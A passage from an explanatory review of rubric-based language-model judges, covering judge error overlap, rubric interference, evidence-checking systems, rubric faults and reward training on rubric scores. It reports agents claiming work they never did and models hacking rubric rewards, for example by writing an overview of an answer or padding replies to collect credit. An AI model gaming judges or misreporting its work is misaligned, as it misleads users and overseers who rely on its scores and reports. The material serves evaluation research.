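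The strongest judges in RuVerBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, shared fewer errors, with an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. These figures are not directly comparable with the 96.0%, which covers only Jev's most confident errors, because RuVerBench's criteria were clearer and its labels more carefully checked. With so little overlap, a panel of the three models could correct many individual mistakes, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by one judge. Even 16.1% is more than chance would produce, since independent judges with error rates of 5% to 9% would share fewer than a tenth of their errors.

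### When one criterion affects another

A judge's verdict on a criterion can also depend on the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. In one example, a judge gave a plausible answer with no citation 3 out of 5 for factual support. When it also rated comprehension and readability in the same request, the factual support score fell to 2 and the comprehension score rose from 3 to 4. Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts.

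On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave a criterion the same verdict 88.7% of the time whether it judged the criterion alone or in a list. Randomness explains little of the difference, since the models agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a request. Every verdict stayed the same for only 36% of replies. This figure is lower because a single changed verdict is enough to exclude a reply. If changes were independent, 88.7% agreement on each of ten criteria would leave all ten unchanged only about 30% of the time.

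Interference makes verdicts inconsistent, but it doesn't show which verdict is right. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the reference on HealthBench. Qwen3-32B agreed with it on 83.0% of verdicts when judging criteria separately and 81.5% when judging them together. Qwen3-8B agreed less often when judging them separately (72.9%) than together (77.3%). The researchers then trained judges to reproduce their separate verdicts when they saw the whole list. On a set of scientific questions, this raised the share of replies for which Qwen3-8B's scores all stayed the same from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench, however, the training lowered that model's agreement with GPT-4.1 on whole lists from 77.3% to 73.1%, so the greater consistency probably didn't make it more accurate.

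### One request per criterion or one for the whole rubric

RuVerBench gives better evidence on accuracy because its labels come from people. Putting four criteria in one request changed judges' scores on research reports by no more than 2 points. On coding logs, putting four or five in one request lowered every judge's score, mostly by 15 to 35 points. A judge reading a log has to find evidence scattered over dozens of commands and results, and apparently does this badly for several criteria at once.

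Judging each criterion in a separate request costs more because the judge has to reread the material each time. For ten criteria and an average coding log, it would read about 494,000 tokens instead of 49,400. The cost rises less than tenfold because Autorubric can store and reuse the part of the prompt that stays the same. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their main conclusions about decision models held whichever way the language models judged. For short texts, judging all the criteria in one request may therefore do little harm to accuracy. A developer worried about interference or the halo effect can compare both methods on a sample.

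Separate requests are one of five safeguards in Autorubric, which can also shuffle the answer options, combine several judges, let a judge answer "cannot assess", and require a reason for every verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch tested some of these on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. The choice of model mattered far more than the safeguards. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Removing several safeguards together lowered these figures by 3.1, 2.7 and 0.2 points.

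No safeguard helped every model. Llama did better without shuffling, and a panel of all three models matched only 57.1% of the labels, fewer than Gemini did alone. Each configuration ran only once, and a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so small differences mean little.

### Fixed criteria and quoted evidence

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a grading method called RULERS to stop a judge from reinterpreting the rubric each time. It has three steps:

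1. **Fix the criteria.** A language model turns the rubric into a checklist with descriptions of the score levels and rules about what counts as evidence. The software then locks this version and uses it for every text.
2. **Require evidence.** The judge marks each item 0 if it is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present, and cites passages. Where possible, a program checks that the citation follows the rules. If five items receive 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the text earns 6 of 10 possible points, which becomes a 4 on a scale of 1 to 6.
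3. **Calibrate the scale.** A formula fitted to 200 texts with human scores maps the judge's results to the human scale. A text that ranks higher than 80% of the sample receives the score at the same position among the human scores.

The third step can improve almost any judge, so Hong and colleagues also calibrated a direct score. The table shows GPT-4o mini's agreement with human scores, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large misses more than small ones:

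| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration accounts for about a third of the gain on argumentative essays, and the rest comes from the checklist and the way RULERS uses it. Dropping the evidence requirement lowered agreement by only 0.02 to 0.05, about as much as the statistical uncertainty. These figures measure agreement on overall scores, not how many checklist verdicts were right. Quotations may still be useful because they let a person inspect a decision. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in an essay, but the judge still decides whether it is a counterargument.

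### Claims checked against the record

An agent can report work it never did, and a judge that reads only the report may give it credit for that work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAURON, a judging system designed to check such reports against the agent's action log and the final contents of its files and accounts.

In the main SAURON example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. SAURON groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. For each group, a model called the investigator searches the log and the files, a small portion at a time. It finds that the report gives Amazon spending as $1,147, while the account data show $1,832.48. It submits each finding as a claim with the location of the source. A separate checker retrieves the source and compares exact values mechanically.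 For claims that need interpretation, the checker asks a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. A final component accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it. The two totals differ here, so the report fails the criterion that they match.

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 2,586 human-labeled criteria from 100 tasks by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON matched the human labels on all but 65 criteria, or 97.5%. It found 97% of the failures that people had marked, and 94% of the failures it reported were among them. F1, which combines these two figures, was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest rival, and 0.65 for Autorubric reading only the agent's final response. SAURON cost about 12 cents per criterion, Gandalf 15 and Autorubric 3.

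The researchers also planted faults such as fabricated claims and failed writes to a file. SAURON caught 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of clean versions. Given the full log, Autorubric caught 84% with 13% false alarms, and Gandalf caught 74% with 7%, so access to the evidence wasn't enough to match SAURON. Removing SAURON's access to the log lowered its F1 by 0.15. Removing its checks on claims lowered F1 by 0.03 but also cut its cost by 40%.

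SAURON also weakens the case for handling every criterion separately. When the researchers gave each criterion its own investigation, F1 fell by 0.01 and the cost rose by 63%. Grouping criteria probably does less harm in SAURON than in RuVerBench because SAURON retrieves short passages and still gives each criterion its own verdict.

In 62 of the 65 disagreements, SAURON and the human annotators differed over how to read the criterion, not over the facts, so better evidence can't settle them. In 34 cases, SAURON marked a criterion as failed because of its literal wording or one small clause, while the annotators thought the agent had done what the criterion was for.

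### A judge that can count

Language models count unreliably when they only read the text. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) let their judge, ReVeR, run Python code. One prompt required at least 15 uses of the letter p. ReVeR ran a short program, found 16 in one reply and 13 in the other, and chose the reply with 16 in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a judge without tools, had the same rule but chose the reply with 13 every time.

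ReVeR scores replies first by how many strict requirements they meet, and uses ratings of general quality only to break ties. On pairs of replies that tested explicit instructions, its better version chose the preferred reply 83.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for Rubric-ARM. Over 11 sets of pairs, it averaged 69.1% and Rubric-ARM averaged 66.3%. Access to Python alone doesn't explain the gain, because the untrained model on which ReVeR is based also had it and scored 70.7% on the explicit instructions and 57.0% overall. These figures measure choices between replies, and a judge can choose the right reply despite a wrong verdict on one criterion.

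### What the tools can't look up

Some of these methods would work for part of a conversation with Lin Xiaoyue. A program could confirm that a quotation is genuine and that the model wrote it before she replied, which would make the quotations that EMPA already collects more trustworthy. A judge could also check whether the model asked a question before giving advice.

But a genuine quotation doesn't show how the quoted words affected her. SAURON couldn't find out whether she felt accepted by opening a file, nor could ReVeR by counting something. Her next message is better evidence, and a rubric could require the judge to quote it before crediting any effect, but the judge would still have to decide whether she meant it.

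Calibration has the same problem, because RULERS requires texts with trustworthy human scores. EMPA's pilot did not produce such scores, and calibrating to outside observers would build their errors into the judge.

Autorubric lets a judge return "cannot assess" when it can't determine whether a reply meets a criterion. The developer then has to decide how to score that criterion. Suppose "the person feels understood" has a weight of 5, and a reply meets two other criteria with weights of 3 and 2. If the judge can't assess the first criterion and the formula skips it, the reply scores 5 / 5 = 1.0. If the formula counts it as unmet, the reply scores 5 / 10 = 0.5.

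## Who writes the criteria, and what if they are wrong?

Whoever writes the rubric chooses which criteria the judge sees and how much each one counts, and so decides whether that reply scores 1.0 or 0.5. Experts write some rubrics, language models generate others from the task alone, and some systems learn criteria from people's recorded preferences between answers. All three kinds can have flaws, and a bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than using no rubric.

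### Human-written and generated criteria

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which the human preference was known. They kept hard cases, such as pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone. For each task, two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric of their own or with the human-written one:

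| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human-written rubric | Gain over own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues give the gain as 27%, but the figure is in percentage points. DeepSeek's rise of 27.1 points is a relative improvement of 47%.

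Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two human-written criteria picked at random, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself. Sampling up to 32 generated rubrics per task barely changed its accuracy.

In one task, a user asks what 120,000 in savings will grow to over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires asking for the missing rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer with an invented rate of 3% scores higher than a request for the rate. The generated rubrics failed most on safety questions, where judges using them chose correctly in only 25% to 39% of pairs. Judges using human rubrics, which spelled out when to refuse, chose correctly in 89% to 95% of those pairs.

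Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also report that 54% to 76% of generated criteria, depending on the method, matched nothing in the human rubrics. They call these criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because the label would also apply to a sensible criterion that the human authors left out.

Generated rubrics helped a little in that test, but they made judging less accurate in another. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o write criteria from the task alone and then judge 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with one. On a much larger set of human preferences it fell from 67.1% to 55.2%, and Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy fell by similar amounts on both sets. Guessing would be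 right half the time, so the criteria must often have favoured the worse answer or failed to separate the two.

The conflict between the two tests probably comes from how researchers chose the pairs. RubricBench selected answers whose length, polish or tone would mislead a judge without a rubric. DeepSeek did worse than chance on them, so almost any change of method would have helped. The selection also means the gain of 22 to 28 points from human criteria is probably larger than a developer would see on ordinary answers.

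Showing GPT-4o eight sample answers before it wrote the criteria raised its accuracy on JudgeBench to 66.8%. A model that sees only the question tends to write criteria that nearly every answer meets, but with samples it can see where answers differ. On the human preferences, GPT-4o scored 64.7% even with these rubrics, slightly below its result with no rubric.

Human-written rubrics aren't always better. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for research questions in head-to-head matches. Rubrics from its own automated method won 70% of their matches, ordinary generated rubrics 40%, and human-written ones 28%. Experts also disagree on how long a rubric should be. Across four datasets in *Rubricon* (2026), a study of a newer generator, expert rubrics averaged between 7 and 31 criteria.

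### Criteria that suit one model

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduced GER-Eval, which tests whether models can apply criteria they have written themselves. Five models wrote criteria for judging dialogue, general assistance, news summaries and biomedical summaries, usually five to eight per task, and then used them to score answers. Siro and colleagues conclude that each model scored consistently with itself but that agreement between models was limited. A developer who has one model write a rubric and another apply it can't assume that the second will apply it as the first would.

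Even individual models were only modestly consistent when they scored the same answers with and without worked examples in the prompt. Averaged over the five models and four tasks, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.71 under the models' own criteria and 0.76 under human ones, so the models did not apply their own criteria more consistently than human ones. They were least consistent on biomedical summaries, where a judge has to know the subject.

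### Learning criteria from preferences

A developer who has recorded preferences but no experts can look for criteria that explain them. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, do this by contrasting answers. Suppose people preferred a reply that reminded Lin Xiaoyue why she wanted to be a journalist over one that gave her study tips. The method works as follows:

1. A model analyses each reply on the qualities that matter for the task and supports every point with quotations from the request and the reply.
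2. A larger model reads both analyses and writes a short rubric that explains the preference. One criterion might be "connects the person's effort to their own reason for making it".
3. A judge compares the replies again using only this rubric. If it picks the reply that people preferred, the rubric stays in the training data. If not, the system discards it.
4. A smaller model trains on the surviving rubrics and learns to write new ones.

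The resulting rubrics came from about 3,000 training examples. Using them, an 8-billion-parameter judge with no extra training averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks. RM-R1, a judge four times the size that also uses rubrics, averaged 83.5%.

The filter in step 3 is weak, though. A useless rubric that produced random verdicts would pass half the time. The model that writes the rubric is also shown which reply won, so it could write "mentions journalism" as a criterion. That would recover this preference perfectly but be useless for anyone other than Lin.

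In Rubric-ARROW, Jiang and colleagues train the model that writes the criteria and the model that applies them in turn. Both start from a short period of ordinary training on examples from *OpenRubrics* (2025), a collection of rubrics derived from contrasting answers. While the generator is learning, the judge stays fixed. The generator writes several rubrics for a task, the judge scores both answers with each one, and each rubric earns

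reward = (1 if the preferred answer scores higher, otherwise 0) − λ × penalty,

where the penalty grows with length and repetition and λ sets its importance. If a rubric gives the preferred answer 0.7 and the other 0.5, and the penalty term comes to 0.1, the reward is 0.9. Training makes the generator more likely to write rubrics that earn high rewards.

The roles then switch. The generator stays fixed, and the judge scores each answer several times. Suppose the preferred answer gets 0.5 and 0.9, and the rejected answer gets 0.4 and 0.8. Each score for the preferred answer should be above the rejected answer's average of 0.6, and each score for the rejected answer should be below the preferred answer's average of 0.7. Two of the four scores pass, so the judge gets a reward of 0.5.

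Most of the improvement came before the alternating phase. An untrained model that wrote and applied its own rubrics averaged 57.3% over ten test sets. The initial training raised the average to 69.3%, and the alternating phase raised it to 73.1%.

Both rewards also depend only on which answer ranks higher, so neither checks whether the verdict on any single criterion is right. The two models could both come to apply a criterion in a way that differs from its wording but happens to predict preferences. Someone who read the rubric would then misunderstand the score.

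CDRRM's generator is given both of the answers being compared, so its criteria may change from one pair to the next. Rubric-ARROW's generator is given only the task, so a developer can score any number of answers against the same list.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, had three experts examine 85 rubrics from five collections. They sorted the faults into eight types in three groups, and compared how often each fault occurred in human-written and generated rubrics:

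| Group | Fault | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective wording | 53% | 87% |
| | Several requirements in one criterion | 26% | 60% |
| | No facts or procedure to check against | 42% | 47% |
| Content validity | Wrong or needlessly strict requirement | 63% | 20% |
| | Missing criterion | 47% | 37% |
| Consequential validity | Easy to game | 0% | 13% |
| | Too little difference between good and bad answers | 21% | 40% |
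| | The same requirement counted twice | 26% | 23% |

Reliability faults make graders disagree. One of RIFT's examples awards 10 points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed", without explaining either term. Content validity faults make a rubric measure the wrong thing, as in RIFT's example of requiring five academic citations in a haiku about winter. Consequential validity faults cause problems when someone uses the scores. For example, if a rubric gives most of its points for the number of tips in an answer, a writer can raise the score by padding the list. JudgmentBench's legal rubrics would also fail here, because their many ties separate good answers from bad ones too little.

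The table suggests that experts write more precise criteria than models do, but also require things the task didn't ask for. The evidence is thin, because the percentages appear to come from only 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, and the two kinds came from different collections. Rubrics with more faults also matched human preferences less often, but the correlation was only 0.16.

Later work found the same faults in criteria written by medical experts. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models check HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations, for these faults. A majority of the models judged that 89% of the conversations lacked at least one criterion that the request implied. The benchmark has only about two criteria per conversation, so omissions are unsurprising. The five models also disagreed widely about which criteria were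 faulty, even though they agreed well when they used the same criteria to grade answers.

### A limit on every fixed rubric

Better authors could fix many of these faults, but a theorem by Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, concerns a limit that no author can remove. Take any finite list of criteria c₁, …, cₙ, each of which assigns a number with finite variance to every pair of a request and a reply. A rubric predicts quality by a weighted sum:

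prediction = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ + β.

According to the theorem, some true quality function R with nonzero variance is uncorrelated with every such weighted sum. The best prediction is then to give every reply the average quality, and its mean squared error equals the variance of R.

The proof is geometric. With their averages subtracted, the n criteria span at most n dimensions. If there are at least n + 2 possible replies, the space of all possible quality functions has more than n dimensions. It therefore contains a function at right angles to every criterion, which means that function has zero correlation with each of them.

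Here is an invented case with two criteria and four equally likely replies:

| Reply | Names the worry | Gives advice | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The replies that name the worry, B and D, have an average quality of 0, and so do A and C, which don't. Replies that give advice and replies that don't also both average 0, so no weighted sum of the two verdicts can track quality. A rule that checked whether the two verdicts were equal would predict quality perfectly, so the failure in this case comes from adding the verdicts. But no rule that uses only the verdicts could correctly rank two replies of different quality that receive the same verdict on every criterion.

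In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite the theorem both to argue that single-score rewards must fail and as a limit on fixed rubrics. The second use fits better, since an ordinary rubric is a finite list of criteria combined by a weighted sum. A single score is the case with only one criterion, so the theorem applies to both and gives no reason to replace one with the other.

The theorem also doesn't show that fixed rubrics fail often. Its proof chooses the criteria first and then constructs a quality function that defeats them, which may not be a function anyone cares about. The survey goes beyond the theorem when it claims that the probability of a fixed rubric matching true quality approaches zero as tasks grow more diverse. The theorem contains no such probabilities, and deriving them would require an assumption about which quality functions are likely. If the function were drawn at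 random over 1,001 equally likely replies, ten independent criteria would explain about 1% of its variance on average. But people's standards aren't random. They usually relate to accuracy, relevance and safety, which rubrics commonly include. Gupta and colleagues present the result as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and they say it doesn't refute how well those criteria perform in practice.

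Their remedy is to have a model write new criteria for each request. This helps when tasks differ, because a rubric for essays won't suit computer code. But the theorem still applies, because it holds equally for the many possible replies to one request. The model that writes the criteria now has to get them right, and GPT-4o's results on JudgeBench show how poorly this can work.

### Overlap, dependence and weights

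If a rubric contains both "names the person's worry" and "shows an understanding of what troubles them", one good sentence may earn credit twice. Shen and colleagues put a number on the cost. They assume that each criterion favours the better answer on average and that its errors are not too extreme. The chance of a wrong verdict is then at most exp(−Q/2), where

Q = (w · μ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Here w is the vector of weights, μ is how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and Σ gives the size of the criteria's errors and how correlated they are. For two equally good criteria with equal weights, Q = 2μ² / [σ²(1 + r)], where σ² is the variance of each criterion's errors and r is the correlation between the two criteria's errors. Adding the second criterion doubles Q if the errors are independent (r = 0) and leaves Q unchanged if they are identical (r = 1).

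The RRD method splits any criterion that more than two of the eight sample answers meet, and removes near-duplicates. It also reduces the weights of criteria that are correlated with each other. For example, if two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, the two receive weights of about 0.73 each, compared with 1 for the third. On JudgeBench, the splitting and filtering raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.0% with equal weights, and the adjusted weights raised it to 73.3%.

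Scores on two criteria can also be correlated because both identify good answers, and reducing their weights then discards useful evidence. RRD's filter against misleading criteria can similarly discard useful ones, because it drops any criterion that favours answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those from GPT-4o. If the weak model were better at keeping replies short, the filter would drop a sound criterion about brevity.

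Liu, Yan and colleagues randomly removed up to three criteria from each rubric in existing training data, where most rubrics had at least seven. The accuracy of the resulting judge changed by no more than 0.42 points. They take this as proof that some criteria are redundant. The small change may also reflect an easy test, since the judge was right about 95% of the time anyway.

Other criteria make sense only if an earlier one is met. Suppose a legal rubric gives 2 points for identifying the right clause, 3 for explaining what triggers it and 5 for advising on the consequences. A memo that picks the wrong clause but discusses it fluently might earn 8 out of 10 from a careless judge. Chen and colleagues describe a method called GEAR that can make credit for later criteria depend on earlier ones. In this example, the memo would score 0. But if the judge wrongly decided that a perfect memo had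 picked the wrong clause, that memo would also score 0. A veto carries the same risk.

A rubric can favour the wrong answer because of its weights, even when every criterion is reasonable. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a rival system's rubric for a question about the difference between birding and bird watching asked for concision, clear organisation and a neutral tone. An inaccurate answer won on the total even though the judge had noticed the inaccuracy. Style criteria can together outweigh accuracy unless it is weighted heavily enough. Recorded outcomes can guide the choice of weights, which otherwise rests on someone's opinion. In the study of matchmaking sales, new weights brought the total closer to what customers did.

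### Finding and correcting a bad criterion

Defenders of rubrics can reply that a written criterion, however bad, can at least be found and changed. For example, many criteria in HealthBench Professional require "at least one of" or "all of" several things. Dixit and Hosseini split each of these into separate criteria that shared the original points equally, then had the same judge regrade the same answers.

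Splitting a 6-point criterion that lists three items into three 2-point criteria can change an answer's score. If the original criterion required any one item, an answer with one item drops from 6 points to 2. If it required all three, an answer with two items rises from 0 to 4. Scores moved in these directions, falling by 8 to 16 points in conversations with "at least one of" criteria and rising by 19 in those with "all of" criteria. A judge that had only become stricter or more lenient could not have caused both changes.

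The ranking of six models stayed the same, so the wording of the criteria affected absolute scores more than the choice of model. On MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 mental health conversations, splitting the "at least one of" criteria raised most scores slightly. Over half of those criteria are penalties, and splitting a penalty makes it milder.

The experiment identified a cause but couldn't show which version was right. A psychiatrist may have written "at least one of" deliberately, because a reply only needs to offer a crisis line or an emergency number. Correcting a rubric therefore still requires someone who knows what a good answer is.

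Automatic checks can't yet take that person's place. RIFT's detector, a language model that looks for the eight faults, had an F1 of 0.86 for detecting subjective wording. A program that flagged every rubric would have scored about 0.85, because about 73% of the rubrics in RIFT's comparison had that fault. For detecting rubrics that are easy to game, the detector's F1 was 0.

The most useful evidence about Lin's rubric would come from people in her position. If they reported that being asked a question before getting any advice felt like stalling, a developer could delete the criterion "asks before giving advice" and recalculate every old score from the stored verdicts. If a single-score judge also rewarded asking first, the developer would have no separate criterion to delete, and rewording the judge's prompt might change how it scored everything else.

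A missing criterion is harder to find because every line in the rubric may be sound. The developer has to look for replies that scored well but people disliked, then work out what those replies have in common.

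## What happens when models are trained on rubric scores?

When a developer trains a model on a judge's scores, the model learns to write more of whatever the judge overrates, so replies that score well but that people dislike become much more common. This can happen even if the judge overrates only one reply in a hundred, which would barely change a benchmark average.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and receives a number, called a reward, for each one. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of replies to the same request, the judge scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

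advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and replies with a negative one become less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose 1% of a model's replies praise themselves, and the judge wrongly gives those replies an extra 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. In a one-off evaluation, the mistake raises the average score by 0.005. In training with β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of self-praise by e⁵ ≈ 148, so the share of such replies rises from 1% to 60%.

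### A rubric against a direct rating

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 20,000 science questions. Stronger models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini then judged the replies in one of several ways:

- **Direct rating:** a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric.
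- **Reference rating:** a score from 1 to 10 after comparison with the reference answer.
- **Explicit aggregation:** a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, combined by fixed weights of 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.
- **Implicit aggregation:** a single score from 1 to 10 with the rubric in view.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with direct rating, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The method is only partly rubric-grounded, because the judge still chooses the final score.

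HealthBench also grades with a rubric, so the medical model was trained on one list of criteria and tested on another. GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of a real improvement.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

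| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Reference rating | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric without a reference answer added 8.1 points, about as much as a reference answer alone. This is encouraging for non-verifiable tasks, which may have no reference answer. Criteria written by physicians did no better than the best generated criteria, even though physicians also wrote the test.

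Gunjal and colleagues also argue that rubrics make the choice of judge matter less. With four different judges, scores ranged from 25.0% to 27.9% with a rubric and from 22.0% to 25.4% without one, so the range shrank only slightly. The rubric raised the score by 4.7 points with the weakest judge, but by only 0.1 with another.

### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote checklists for 130,000 user requests, then scored pairs of replies from a 7-billion-parameter model on every item. Small programs helped score items such as whether a reply contained a certain word. The smaller model learned from the resulting pairs of better and worse replies, without generating new replies during training.

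The table compares this method with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge giving a single score:

| Benchmark | Before training | Single score | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
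| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved all five results, and it beat the single score on each. The programs don't explain the whole advantage, since the checklist still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them. But the study's title is too strong, because Skywork beat the checklist on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the two tests of general assistance, and by a large margin on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues cite the study in their survey of rubrics as evidence that checklists consistently outperform scalar reward models, but these results don't support that claim.

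The checklist was also worse than Skywork at recognising good replies. On RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs with known preferences, it chose correctly in 80.7% of hard chat pairs and 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with Skywork's 89.9% and 93.0%. A judge's accuracy on such pairs is therefore a poor guide to how useful its scores will be for training a model. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that checklists don't replace safety training.

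In the researchers' early runs, models sometimes hacked the reward by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. So they added a criterion to every checklist that required a direct reply without off-topic material.

### Wrong credit during training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the earlier *Rubrics as Rewards*, with which it shares three authors. The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as in the earlier work, and with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

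With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Part of the rise may have come from real improvements running out, which would leave mistakes as a larger share of new credit. But the HealthBench score of the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the end of training.

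In 36% of the wrong credits, the judge accepted a reply that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something the reply had only implied or left out, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria would remove one source of error but wouldn't help much with the other two.

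Using a stronger judge in training didn't correct the rubric's faults. Other strong judges preferred the resulting model to the original only when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in reward signals. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, probably because many criteria rewarded replies for including particular points.

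Judges without a rubric have hidden preferences too, so their verdict doesn't settle which model was better. A preference for length probably doesn't explain their verdict, though, because Mahmoud and colleagues associate the criteria behind the gains with longer replies. Their results suggest that HealthBench scores can rise while the replies get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

They also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. The developer has the model write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measures how much less likely the model is to produce those same replies without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. Across four runs, this measure correlated with the three-model panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97.

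### Errors among the best answers

Wrong scores do the most damage when they concern the best answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show this with a formula for the ideal result of training. They measure an answer's true quality by the share of the original model's answers that it beats. If the judge's scores u are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the trained model's average quality is

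∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)],

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer with score u. The factor e^(u/β) gives the highest scores far more weight than the rest. At β = 0.1, a perfect judge produces a model that beats the original 90.0% of the time. If the judge ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order, the figure is still 89.8%. If it reverses the better half instead, the figure drops to 59.5%.

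Yes-or-no criteria often fail to separate good answers from excellent ones, because both can meet every item. With GRPO, if every reply in a group gets full marks, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that verdicts from generated rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preferences on 66.2% of answer pairs from a weaker model but 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the lower figure doesn't mean the rubrics usually favoured the worse answer. Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness when one model wrote criteria and another applied them. Across ten test sets, this method identified the preferred answer 42.1% of the time when it scored answers separately and 71.3% when it compared them.

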